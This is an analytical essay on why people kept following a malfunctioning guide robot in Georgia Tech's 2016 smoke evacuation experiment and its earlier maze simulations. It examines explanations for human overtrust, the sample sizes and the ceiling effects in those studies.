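# Why Seeing a Robot Malfunction Often Fails to Stop People Following It

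## The finding and the explanations offered for it

Roboticists have proposed using mobile robots to guide people out of burning buildings. An exit sign keeps pointing to a stairwell even after smoke has filled it, and human instructions can be badly wrong. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told occupants to go back to their desks. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that a robot could adapt to an emergency as it develops. A robot could also go wrong. In the worst case, Wagner notes, it could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. The harm then depends on whether people notice the problem and stop following the robot.

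*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), describes an experiment in which people followed a robot guide through smoke even though it had made mistakes earlier, on the way to a meeting room. They could have left by the door they had come in by. Watching a guide get lost ought to make people less willing to follow it the next time. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Robinette said in the press release announcing the result, Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

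The finding has lasted better than any explanation of it. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on how robots should keep out of the way of evacuating crowds, still cites people blindly following a faulty robot as a risk of giving robots authority in a crisis. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, and colleagues conceded in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that the research had left many factors unexplored.

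### What a failure could change

Engineers use "failure" for a robot's departure from correct service, and they often trace it back through a chain of causes. In an example from *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, an overexposed camera image (the fault) makes the robot miss a white glue bottle (the error), so the robot leaves the bottle out of the objects it reports (the failure). A person standing next to the robot sees only the failure. *Helping or watching it happen* describes the difficulty of inferring the rest from the robot's visible behaviour and from what people already expect of robots. A robot that circles a room twice may be lost, but it may also be checking something or following a route that somebody chose for it.

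The timing of the failure also matters. A *prior failure* is an error the participant witnesses before the decision that the researchers measure. A *concurrent failure* happens during that decision, as when the robot points into a blocked room. The usual prior failure in these studies is *circuitous guidance*, in which the robot takes a needlessly long route to the goal. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, distinguish this from incorrect guidance, in which the robot stops at a spot with no exit. A forgiving person could count circuitous guidance as a success, since the robot does reach the goal.

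Any of these failures could change what people notice, what they say they trust, and what they do, without necessarily changing all three. Noticing includes recognising odd behaviour as a failure. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review that drew on 52 studies, treats when people perceive a failure separately from how failures alter their view of the robot. *Self-reported trust* is what a participant says about trusting the robot, usually on a questionnaire. *Compliance* is doing what the robot asks or indicates, whatever one thinks of it.

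Compliance is an imperfect measure of trust. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, treat a decision to use a system as a proxy for trust, but they acknowledge that other things, such as habit, can produce the same behaviour. Robinette and colleagues describe two ways in which people's behaviour and reported trust can differ. A person may follow the robot without reporting trust because they have another motive, such as the novelty of following a robot, or may report trust because it sounds like the nice answer and then walk off alone. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, point out that people who complete a questionnaire after the evacuation may conclude, solely from having followed the robot, that they must have trusted it.

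### Trust, and two ways of having too much of it

Wagner and colleagues define trust as a person's belief, when they have put something at risk, that another party will act in a way that reduces that risk. By this definition, someone who follows a robot out of trust accepts a risk in the belief that the robot will reduce it. Other researchers call trust an attitude, or a willingness to be vulnerable.

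Wagner and colleagues attach conditions to the definition, which they write in the notation of game theory. For following a robot in an evacuation to count as trust, the person must have an alternative whose outcome does not depend on the robot, such as a door they already know. Following a robot that is right must be better than leaving by the known door, which must in turn be better than following a robot that is wrong. The person must also think it likely enough that the robot is right. Finally, the person must *recognise* the alternative, though Wagner and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, since social pressure can make one option feel like the only one.

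Risk, in the same framework, is a loss weighted by its probability. Where things can go wrong in only one way, it reduces to

R = L × p

L is how much worse off the person will be if they follow the robot and it is wrong, and p is their estimate of the chance that it is wrong. The person then compares the risk, R, with the amount of risk they will accept. Seeing the robot fail should raise p. As a hypothetical example, if someone's estimate of p rises from 0.05 to 0.5 after the robot gets lost, the risk of following it is ten times higher, even though the fire is the same. Wagner and colleagues therefore expected that people who had seen the robot fail would refuse its guidance in the smoke.

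*Overtrust* is relying on a robot because one overestimates its abilities or underestimates the risk of relying on it. The Georgia Tech researchers separate these two mistakes. A person may credit the robot with abilities or intentions it lacks, and so underestimate p, or may misjudge the risk in the situation, and so underestimate L, for example by taking the smoke for a nuisance when it is a danger. In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) draw a similar distinction between believing that a robot can perform a function it cannot and accepting too much risk because one expects the robot to take care of it. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a later definition from the same circle of researchers that matches the equation almost term by term, in which the person underestimates the loss, the chance that the robot will make a mistake,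 or both.

Some researchers use "overtrust" more loosely. Ullrich and colleagues apply it to anyone who "seemingly trusts—or at least uses" a system beyond its real capabilities. This definition is convenient when researchers can observe only behaviour, but it can't explain that behaviour, because everyone who follows a broken robot then overtrusts it by definition. The narrower sense allows for people who comply without any mistaken belief. For example, someone who correctly suspects that the smoke is part of an experiment can follow the robot without misjudging either it or the danger.

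### Five explanations, and two that are easy to miss

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested in their press release that the robot had become an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. This combines two explanations, authority and time pressure, and either could be true without the other.

Under time pressure, people may feel they have no time to weigh a robot's earlier failure and so follow the nearest instruction. Wagner describes people in an evacuation as tense, confused and pliable, reacting to a robot without considering how well it has performed. Stress hormones may contribute, in which case danger matters as well as the deadline. But time pressure alone does not explain why people follow the robot; something else must make it the default. People in fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they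 know, and a rushed person with that habit would walk past the robot.

Perceived authority could be part of the explanation. The robot in the 2016 experiment had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and people may obey something that looks official much as they obey a fire warden, or as participants obeyed the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. People can obey an authority even when they have a low opinion of it. They can also undergo a *responsibility shift*, feeling less responsible because the robot appears to be in charge, even when nobody else is there.

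Another explanation is that participants were deferring to the experimenter rather than the robot. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the researchers expect and so shape their behavior. A robot provided by a university, waiting outside the door with its arms lit up, is a fairly strong cue. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the 2016 researchers wondered whether participants had followed the robot out of politeness, because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment, or because they knew they were in no real danger. The last reason differs a little from the others because it concerns a belief about safety (L is close to zero because a university would not put its volunteers in a real fire) and involves no wish to please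 anyone.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means feeling less responsible for a decision because others are present who could also act. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied it by letting smoke into a room where people sat waiting, alone or with others. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a robot might take the place of the other person, so that people can share the blame with it if things turn out badly. That stretches the original idea, which requires other people, so "responsibility shift" is a better name. The effect of diffusion also depends on the request. In an evacuation, objecting to the robot takes more effort than following it, so silent bystanders should make compliance more common. If the robot asks for a favour, complying takes effort, and each bystander may leave it to someone else.

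People may also follow the robot because they believe it knows more than they do. In the Georgia Tech press release, Wagner said that people seem to think robots know more about the world than robots actually do, and to believe that robots never make mistakes. Seeing a robot make a mistake contradicts the second belief but hardly weakens the belief that it is better informed, since a robot that steers badly round a corridor might still have a live connection to the building's smoke detectors. A participant who thinks this way is being reasonable, and is not overtrusting the robot if it does have that connection.

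In their discussion of the experiment, Wagner and colleagues raise two further possibilities that deserve more attention than they get. One is that people under stress may fix on the most obvious route and overlook everything else, and a lit-up robot with moving arms is more obvious than an exit sign. A person in that state never compares the robot with the door they came in by. They are not trusting the robot by the definition above, because they do not see that they have a choice, and evidence about its reliability will not matter until they see another option.

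The other explanation is that people do not regard an earlier detour as evidence about emergency guidance. They may think less of the robot's sense of direction after the detour and still suppose that evacuating a building is a separate function, programmed and tested with more care. Ullrich and colleagues attribute overtrust partly to the opposite habit, in which people generalise too freely from success in one situation to success in another. Both accounts can be true if people generalise from a robot's successes but not from its failures, though that is a convenient asymmetry to assume.

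### What should happen if each explanation is true

Each explanation implies that changing some features of the situation will affect whether people follow the robot, and that changing others will not. The predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms. They apply to people who have already seen the robot fail and are in an evacuation where following it is the easy option.

| Explanation | Feature to change | Compliance should | A change that should matter little |
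|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Remove the clock: same danger, ample time to decide | Fall | Removing the official sign |
| Perceived authority | Remove the official sign from the robot | Fall | Removing the clock |
| Deference to the experimenter | Remove the experimenter, and the knowledge that there is an experiment | Fall | Showing that the robot lacks information |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Add passive bystanders, or take them away | Rise with bystanders, fall without them | Removing the clock |
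| Belief that the machine knows more | Show that the robot lacks information, for example that it has no link to the alarms | Fall | Adding or removing bystanders |
| Attention fixed on the robot | Point out the other exit just before the decision | Fall | Removing the experimenter |
| Detour not taken as evidence | Stage the earlier failure in an evacuation drill | Fall | Removing the clock |

In practice these changes are hard to make one at a time. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" suggest both expertise and rank, so removing them weakens both influences at once. A cleaner test of authority would leave the sign in place and tell people that the robot has no information about the fire. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) observes that people leaving a building tend to form crowds and follow them, so a bystander who starts walking becomes a competing guide. Only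 bystanders who stay put test diffusion of responsibility. Having the experimenter leave the room is not enough to remove the experimenter's influence, because participants still know that they signed up for a study, and ethics boards will not let researchers avoid this problem by putting unsuspecting people in real danger.

A fall in compliance when the sign is removed would not by itself explain why the earlier failure did not matter. Removing the sign might make everyone less willing to follow, including people whose robot had worked perfectly. An informative experiment would vary both the failure and the suspected cause, then check whether, with the cause removed, people who saw the robot fail follow it less than people who did not.

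Such an experiment can only work if a fair number of people refuse to follow the robot in at least one condition. Suppose that 97 in 100 people follow a robot that has worked and 95 in 100 follow one that has failed. The failure may have had no effect, or it may have badly shaken people's confidence in a situation where they would follow the robot anyway. This is called a *ceiling effect*, where the results in every condition are so close to 100% that the study cannot show a difference between them.

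## The 2016 smoke experiment at Georgia Tech

Paul Robinette ran the smoke experiment for his doctorate, working with Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner. The group had already tried a version on a computer screen, where many participants abandoned a robot that had got lost. They then set out to repeat it with a physical robot and smoke that people could smell.

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Twenty-six took part in the main experiment, which compared a robot that guided people well with one that got lost. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports that volunteers received $10 each and that, after everyone in the main experiment had followed the robot, the researchers added three conditions with 16 more people to find out what would make someone refuse.

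### From the front door to the smoke

Participants came to a campus building expecting to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a test on it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers also told them that the study was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. This was true but incomplete, because nobody mentioned an emergency. Knowing that the robot's navigation was being tested may have softened the effect of its later mistakes, because it gave participants a reason to expect them.

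In a 2016 WUSF radio interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette described the robot as having a red base with four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot", and two arms holding wands lit with LEDs. The group had chosen the arms after testing several designs. Wagner reports that in those tests, a robot with a changeable display and more than one arm gave evacuees the clearest directions. During the experiment, a hidden researcher steered the robot, an arrangement that roboticists call a Wizard-of-Oz design.

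The robot led 13 people straight to the conference room. The other 13 saw the prior failure, in which the robot went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

The participant then sat behind a closed door with a survey about robots and a magazine article. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door to find the smoke and the robot, which now had its lights on and its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. (The Monitor describes the sign as unlit during the walk to the conference room and lit during the emergency, so the robot that people met in the smoke looked rather different from the one that had got lost.)

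The participants had never seen the back exit, and Robinette said in the interview that it had no exit sign. The front door, which they had come through a few minutes earlier, had one. Anyone who relied on memory or on the building's signs would therefore have left by the front door. But according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's published account, smoke filled the hallway through which participants had entered, so the familiar way out was also the smoky one.

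### Twenty-six out of twenty-six

All 26 people followed the robot, 13 of 13 after good guidance and 13 of 13 after the detour.

The count leaves out four people. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions two participants who never left the room and two whom the researchers dropped from the study, which implies that 30 people started and 26 followed the robot. Leaving out the two who stayed is reasonable because they never had to choose between the robot and the front door, but it means that "everyone followed" describes only people who had already decided to respond to the alarm.

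How much can 13 people show about the effect of a detour? Suppose that q is the true proportion of people who would refuse to follow the robot after seeing it get lost. The chance that none of 13 people refuse is then (1 − q) multiplied by itself 13 times. A two-sided 95% confidence interval contains every value of q for which that chance is at least 2.5%, so its upper end comes from solving

(1 − q)¹³ = 0.025

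which gives q = 1 − 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.247. Seeing no refusals among 13 people is therefore compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from zero to about 25%.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in compliance, even one large enough to matter in a building with hundreds of people. If the detour stopped one person in ten from following the robot, all 13 people in an experiment this size would still follow it about a quarter of the time. If it stopped one in five, that would happen about once in 18 attempts. Since nobody refused the robot that had worked, at least five of the 13 people in the detour group would have had to refuse for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level).

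The experiment would probably have detected a large drop in following after a malfunction. If half of all people would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, the chance of 13 in a row following it would be one in 8,192. I use half because roughly that share of participants stopped following in some of the group's earlier computer simulations. Although the sample was small, people in the smoke behaved differently from those in the simulations.

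A larger sample would have narrowed the interval but not removed the ceiling effect. Somebody who would refuse only if they thought the robot was at least 80% likely to be wrong will follow it whether they put the chance at 5% or, after a detour, at 50%. A thousand such people would give a very precise estimate of 100% compliance in both groups, even though those who saw the detour trusted the robot much less.

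One way round this is to make following less attractive, so that some people refuse even a robot that has worked well. The other is to record more than the choice of exit, such as how long people hesitate at the door. Wagner has since mapped people's paths in virtual evacuations, where some participants set off towards the robot's exit and then turned to follow a crowd. A similar measure could have detected doubts in people who still ended up at the back door.

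### The missing comparison without a robot

Every participant who opened the conference room door found a robot outside, so the experiment did not directly measure where people would have gone in the smoke without one. The group had made such a comparison before. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard put 15 volunteers through seven virtual scenarios each, one of them without a robot.

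The omission matters because people who followed the robot might have gone the same way without it. If nine in ten would have turned away from the smoke and found the back exit on their own, the robot had almost no effect on the result, and its earlier detour would have been irrelevant.

Research on real fires makes this unlikely. People usually leave a building by the way they came in, even when another exit is better. Benthorn and Frantzich (1996), in *Fire alarm in a public building*, recount several cases, two of them from the work of the psychologist Jonathan Sime. When people evacuated a bar at the Summerland leisure complex on the Isle of Man in 1973, 37 of the 60 guests left by the entrance and 23 by the emergency exit. Fourteen of the 15 staff used the emergency exit, which was the door they had come in by. In a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, 71% of the customers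 took a staircase they normally used to reach the restaurant. No customers took the evacuation-only staircase, although 41% of the staff did.

Benthorn and Frantzich also ran their own experiment at an IKEA store in Helsingborg, Sweden. They exposed shoppers to a fire alarm one at a time and watched which exit each person chose. Shoppers started either about equally far from the ordinary exit and the emergency exit, or about twice as far from the ordinary exit. The researchers kept the emergency door closed for half of the people and open for the other half. People preferred the ordinary exit unless it was both twice as far away and the emergency door stood open, so that they could see outside. In that case, almost everyone took the emergency exit.

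At Summerland, a bit over a third of the guests left by an exit they had not come in through. That figure can't be applied directly to a campus building in Georgia, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Even if three people in four would have gone to the back exit unprompted, the chance that all 26 would do so is less than one in a thousand, so the robot almost certainly changed where some people went.

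It's harder to say how much of the robot's influence came from its being a robot. The IKEA result shows that a strong enough visual cue at the moment of decision can overcome people's preference for a familiar exit, and the cue there was an open door, which has no authority or expertise. Brightly lit arms in a smoky hallway might work the same way. The participants were also not very familiar with the front door, since they had used it only once, while many shoppers in Manchester presumably knew their staircase well. The alarm also gave no directions. Benthorn and Frantzich found that people tend to hear a ringing alarm as a general warning, or mistake it for a telephone or school bell, and seldom take it as a signal to evacuate. Someone who stepped into the hallway wondering what the noise meant could infer from the robot's pointing arms that they should leave.

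A version of the experiment without a robot would have provided a baseline. A version with a lit arrow on a stand would have been more informative, because it would have separated the effect of a clear pointer from the effect of a machine that people might regard as an official or an expert. The arrow could not have gotten lost on the way to a conference room beforehand, as the robot did, but if 13 out of 13 people had followed it, there would be less need to explain why people followed the robot despite its mistake.

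### What the participants said

The survey after the evacuation is the main evidence about what people were thinking. Most of those who had seen the robot make a mistake said they had recognised it as one. This rules out the simplest explanation of the result, that the staged failure was too subtle for anybody to notice. They may still have thought the mistake had no bearing on the emergency.

When the researchers asked whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, 81% of participants said yes. If that is a percentage of the 26 people in the main experiment, 21 said yes and five followed the robot without calling it trust. The 81% is weak evidence of trust at the time of the decision, since Wagner and colleagues think that people worked backwards from what they had done. Benthorn and Frantzich describe a more general process, called consolidation, in which people who have made a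 choice come to see the option they took as better, and the one they passed over as worse, than they did before choosing. They add that time pressure can cause consolidation even in decisions that wouldn't normally produce it. The experiment seems an ideal setting for it, since participants made a hurried choice in a smoky hallway and then answered a questionnaire.

The small minority of participants who did not describe following the robot as trust may be more informative, because trust was an easy and flattering answer. They followed the robot like everyone else, so their answers show that some people complied without reporting trust.

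According to Wagner's slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their answers on a confusion scale changed noticeably. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but hadn't felt in immediate danger. These people saw little risk in following a bad guide, so they could have thought the robot was useless and still followed it.

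Wagner and colleagues counter this reading by noting that people followed the robot whether or not they had found the experiment realistic. This is weak evidence because everybody followed, so people who believed in the fire and people who didn't had the same rate of compliance. The ceiling effect hides any influence of belief, just as it hides any influence of the detour. The observation does show that disbelief was not necessary for following, since some people who found the emergency realistic followed too.

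Few participants noticed the exit sign, and many said they had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues take this as support for the idea that stress had fixed people's attention on the robot's route. However, *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research* (Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) lists failure to observe exit signs among the repeated findings of studies of real fires, none of which involved a robot. The participants didn't need a sign to know about the front entrance, because they had walked in through it minutes before. For the explanation to work, the robot would also have to have kept them from thinking of that entrance, and a question about the sign can't show whether it did.

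### The researchers' own explanations and doubts

Some participants said they had followed the robot because of the words on its sign. The Monitor quotes the researchers' concern that people "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after it has made mistakes in a related task. Robinette drew the same lesson in the radio interview, saying that people will generally believe a robot that says it can do something. On this view, the sign was a claim that the robot was competent at its stated purpose, and its poor performance at finding a conference room did not refute that claim because the stated purpose was a different task.

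This fits the suggestion that people treat evacuation as a separate function, and the suggestion that they believe the machine knows more. It fits less well with the researchers' proposal, made the same week, that people saw the robot as an authority figure. But the sign suggests rank as well as expertise, and the participants who mentioned it could have meant either.

Robinette compared the result to satellite navigation, which people keep using despite stories of drivers it has sent the wrong way. The analogy is imperfect because most people who follow a navigation system have done so successfully many times, so one error is a small part of a long record. The participants who saw the detour had watched this robot guide somebody only once, and badly. If the comparison helps explain their behaviour, it must be because people carry over a good opinion of guidance machines in general, which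 one robot's poor performance does little to change.

The researchers acknowledged that participants might have followed the robot out of politeness, a sense of obligation to finish the study, or the knowledge that a university would not endanger them. They also wondered whether age mattered, since young students might trust technology more than other people do. The experiment could not test this because nearly all the participants were students. Running a fake fire on a campus also raised a practical problem, since anyone who heard about the smoke from a friend would probably hear about the robot too. Wagner has pointed out that word can spread quickly among potential participants, so such experiments have to be finished within a few days.

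### What stayed the same for everyone

The two groups in the main experiment differed only in the route the robot took to the conference room. That is a good way to test whether a detour matters, but every other possible reason for following the robot was the same for all 26 participants.

| Feature | How it was in the main experiment | Explanation it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | "Emergency Guide Robot" on every robot | Perceived authority; belief that the machine knows more |
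| Lights and arms | Lit and pointing in every emergency | Attention fixed on the robot |
| Urgency | Smoke and an alarm every time | Time pressure |
| Experimenter | A volunteer in a university study every time | Deference to the experimenter |
| Company | One participant at a time | Diffusion of responsibility |

The sign in particular may have influenced participants. Wagner said that in the group's design tests, adding seemingly trivial features such as signs could change the outcome of an experiment, and participants said the sign had influenced them. But every participant met a robot with the sign, so the experiment could not isolate its effect.

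Participants had no countdown or deadline, so the urgency came entirely from the smoke and the alarm. Some said they didn't feel in immediate danger, which suggests they felt little urgency, but they still followed the robot. This is weak evidence against the idea that people followed because they had no time to think.

The experiment weakens only one explanation, diffusion of responsibility. Each participant faced the smoke and the robot with no other evacuee present, and every one followed the robot, so bystanders can't have caused the compliance. Bystanders might still raise compliance in situations where it is lower to begin with. The results are not evidence against a responsibility shift.

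Deference to the experimenter is harder to assess, but one of the additional conditions helps a little. In the "broken robot" condition, which had five participants, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. If people simply took their opinion of the robot from the experimenter, they should not have followed it in the emergency. The researchers reported that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that stopped people from following, so all five presumably followed the robot anyway.

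All five participants followed the robot, which is striking, but the group was so small that the 95% interval for the refusal rate reaches 52%. Following it may also have been reasonable. A participant who has heard that the robot is broken, and then finds it outside the door with its lights on and its arms moving, might reasonably suppose that somebody has fixed it. Or they might suppose that the people running the study put it there for a reason. That would be deference to the experimenter after all, but to what the experimenter seems to want rather than to what the experimenter said.

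### Robots that failed during the emergency

The remaining two conditions were an "immobilised robot", with five participants, and "incorrect guidance", with six. In the incorrect guidance condition, the robot pointed during the emergency towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. This was a concurrent failure, and this time some people stopped following the robot's directions.

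Robinette said in the radio interview that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood beside it without heading for either exit, and three went to the front door, where they had come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 people in the three additional conditions did too.

The three people who went to the front door were probably not split evenly between conditions. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports in its abstract that most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had entered. With six participants, "most" means at least four, so at most two of the three people at the front door can have come from this condition. At least one must have been following a broken or immobilised robot. If only errors during the emergency put people off, that person most likely had the immobilised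 robot, which might well count as visibly failing at the time because it was stuck in place when the alarm went off.

Wagner and colleagues later wrote that 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed, or 93%, "followed or stood by the robot", which leaves two departures, one fewer than in Robinette's totals. The difference is small, but one person is enough to change the conclusion about a condition with five or six participants. The 93% also combines people who saw a detour with people whom the robot sent towards a blocked room, and it counts standing next to the robot in a smoky hallway as following it. It therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which people follow a robot after a prior failure.

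The contrast between prior and concurrent failure is believable, but it rests on the behaviour of a handful of students. By Robinette's totals, at most four of the six people in the incorrect guidance condition declined to follow the robot: two who left by the front door and two who stood still. None of the 13 people declined after the detour. If all four count as refusing, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004 on Fisher's exact test). The evidence is much weaker if only the two who walked out count (p ≈ 0.09). The researchers also added the incorrect guidance condition after the main experiment was over, so people were not randomly assigned between the two groups.

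There are good reasons to expect people to follow the robot in the smoke even after watching it get lost. The detour can affect their choice only if they remember it, decide that it reflects a lasting fault, decide that the fault applies to emergency exits as well as conference rooms, and then judge that the front door is a better choice. They can fail at any of these steps, and a confused person staring at the robot's lit arms may never begin this reasoning.

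When the robot points to a dark room full of furniture, participants can see for themselves that there is no way out. In the risk equation, a prior failure changes the estimated chance that the robot is wrong, while a concurrent failure lets participants see that it is wrong. How the robot performed earlier, or what information it might have about the rest of the building, then makes no difference.

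Concurrent failure also makes the robot physically harder to follow. After the detour, following it meant walking down a hallway to a door, but in the incorrect guidance condition it meant getting past furniture into the dark. Participants who were following out of politeness, or because the study seemed to require it, might do the first but not the second. A route that looks bad also gives people a reason to look for a better one, which would make them less likely to follow the robot simply because it was the most obvious option. Nearly all of the proposed explanations therefore predict that this kind of failure will reduce compliance, so the reduction does little to show which of them is right.

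The people who did not leave are harder to explain. Some participants went towards the dark room anyway. It is hard to believe they did so merely because the robot's guidance looked like the most sensible option, although someone who was sure the smoke was harmless might have gone to see what was in there. The two people who stood beside the robot are just as puzzling. They had stopped following its directions, or had never started, but they didn't use the door they knew either. They may have been waiting for the robot to correct itself, or for a member of the research team to tell them the exercise was over.

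The behavior of the three who went to the front door suggests that participants had the study in mind. According to Robinette, they found the experimenter there and asked what was going on. Participants would do this if they thought something had gone wrong with the study, though people escaping what they believed was a fire might ask the same question. Robinette said the researchers had found nothing to distinguish these three from everyone else.

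Finally, the two kinds of failure differed in more than their timing. On the detour, the robot led people inefficiently to the right place, whereas with the dark room it directed them to the wrong place. An experimenter could separate the effects of timing and type of failure by having the robot lead people to a blocked, empty room on the way to the meeting, then point to a plausible exit once the smoke appeared. If people still followed, the timing of the failure would be what mattered. If they refused, that would show that the original 13 had forgiven the robot partly because it had only wasted a minute of their time.

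## Timed simulations in which half the participants stopped following

Before the smoke experiment, the Georgia Tech group ran several evacuations as computer simulations, and many participants stopped following a robot that had failed. Georgia Tech's press release about the smoke experiment, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), notes the contrast and adds that the simulations had no realistic emergency. But the simulations had a countdown, which the smoke experiment lacked. If people follow failed robots because they are too hurried to take the failure into account, the countdown should have kept them following.

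### Choosing a guide for a maze

Robinette and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, to run the two maze experiments they published in 2017. Each participant steered through a maze of rooms and corridors that resembled an office building and had only one exit. Before starting, they chose whether to have a robot guide them, and they made the same choice for a second maze. In the first maze, an efficient robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A circuitous robot tried many routes and took about 90 seconds. A third robot drove to a corner with no exit and stopped there.

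The researchers needed several attempts to find failures that people would recognise. In pilot studies they tried a robot that drove in loops, one that got stuck against a wall just short of the exit, and one that searched everywhere except where the exit was. People did not understand that the robot at the wall was stuck, and some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped these failures, partly because they made the experiment too long. The pilots show that people can follow a failing robot for a long time because they haven't worked out that it is failing.

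In the first experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus by getting out within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. Everyone received the full payment in the end, but nobody knew this beforehand. The researchers told participants that people typically earned about $1.00 with a robot that found the exit quickly, nothing with one that didn't, and $0.50 without a robot. If p is the chance that the robot won't find the exit quickly, using it is worth (1 − p) × $1.00 on average, which is more than $0.50 only when p is below one half. Someone who cared only about the money should therefore have gone back to a failed robot only if they still thought it more likely than not to find the exit quickly.

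Of the 106 participants, 90 chose the robot for the first maze, and Robinette and colleagues analysed the second choices of those 90, with 30 people for each kind of robot. After good guidance, 25 of 30 chose the robot again, compared with 42 of 60 after a failure, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). Reported trust differed much more, with 24 of 30 people saying they had trusted the efficient robot and only 24 of 60 saying so of a failed one. Robinette, Wagner and Howard had earlier reported, in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), that 26% of participants in the same experiments followed the robot in the second maze while saying they did not trust it.

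Hindsight doesn't seem to have exaggerated this mismatch much. The researchers asked about trust after the second maze, where the robot always behaved as it had in the first, so people who went back to a failing robot had by then watched it fail twice. The second failure could have made them remember trusting the robot less than they had when they chose it. But after the first maze, about 93% of the people whose robot had just failed still said they had trusted it when they made their choice.

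### Sixty seconds to survive

In the second experiment, Robinette and colleagues gave participants the goal of surviving a simulated emergency instead of earning a bonus. They told 129 new participants that the study was about how people leave buildings in emergencies, and asked them to act as they would in a real one. A timer in the middle of the screen counted down the 60 seconds they had to get out. The circuitous robot took 90 seconds to reach the exit, so anyone who stayed with it would not survive. The robot that gave incorrect guidance stopped after about 30 seconds, at least another 30 seconds from the exit.

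This time 29 of 30 people chose the robot again after good guidance, compared with 31 of 60 after a failure. Similarly, 27 of 30 reported trusting the robot after good guidance, compared with 22 of 60 after a failure.

People were also warier from the start. Thirty-nine of the 129 refused the robot for the first maze, compared with 16 of 106 in the bonus version, and many said they would not trust a machine with their survival. They refused even though this robot had emergency-guide signs and two waving arms, while the one in the bonus version was a plain TurtleBot, a small research robot. The analysis again left out those who refused at the start, so the 31 of 60 includes only people who had initially been willing to use a robot.

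Robinette and colleagues conclude that people act on their distrust when the risk is high enough, and their results offer some support for this. A failure reduced use of the robot by 45 percentage points in the emergency version and by 13 points in the bonus version. The difference between those effects is about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would normally produce. But the robot, the wording and the time limit changed along with the stakes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of risk. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI advice, found a tendency in the other direction. People with more at stake deliberated for longer and tended to accept the AI's wrong advice more often, although the difference was not significant.

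The kind of failure made almost no difference. In the bonus version, 21 of 30 people went back to the robot that had taken a roundabout route, and 21 of 30 went back to the one that had stopped in a corner. In the emergency version, the numbers were 15 and 16. Similarly, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid about as much to use an AI tool after seeing it fail at easy tasks as after seeing it fail at hard ones.

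The smoke experiment did not show whether people forgave the detour because it came early or because it was a mild failure. The maze results suggest that timing mattered more, but the evidence is indirect, because both failures in the mazes had the same consequence for participants and may have seemed equally bad to them.

### Why people went back

After each maze, participants explained their choice in writing. Adding up the reasons that Robinette and colleagues list for people who returned to a failed robot gives these totals:

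| Reason for choosing the failed robot again | Bonus version (42 people) | Emergency version (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| The robot did better than they would alone | 9 | 8 |
| It would do better the second time | 6 | 6 |
| They had not realised it did badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly, so it seemed trustworthy | 0 | 2 |

The totals are rough because the researchers left out some comments and some people gave more than one reason, but curiosity was the most common reason in both versions. Wanting to see what the robot will do next is reason enough to follow it when the danger is pretend. If the 13 curious people in the emergency version had refused, only about 18 of 60 (30%) would have gone back.

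Participants who thought the robot was better than no help were being reasonable, since they did not know the maze and the researchers had told them that only about half of people survived without a robot. The people in the smoke had less reason to think this way, because they knew where the front door was. People in a real building could also keep following a robot because they expect it to improve. Five of the six people who gave this reason in the bonus version had watched the robot stop in a corner, and they apparently thought it would not happen again.

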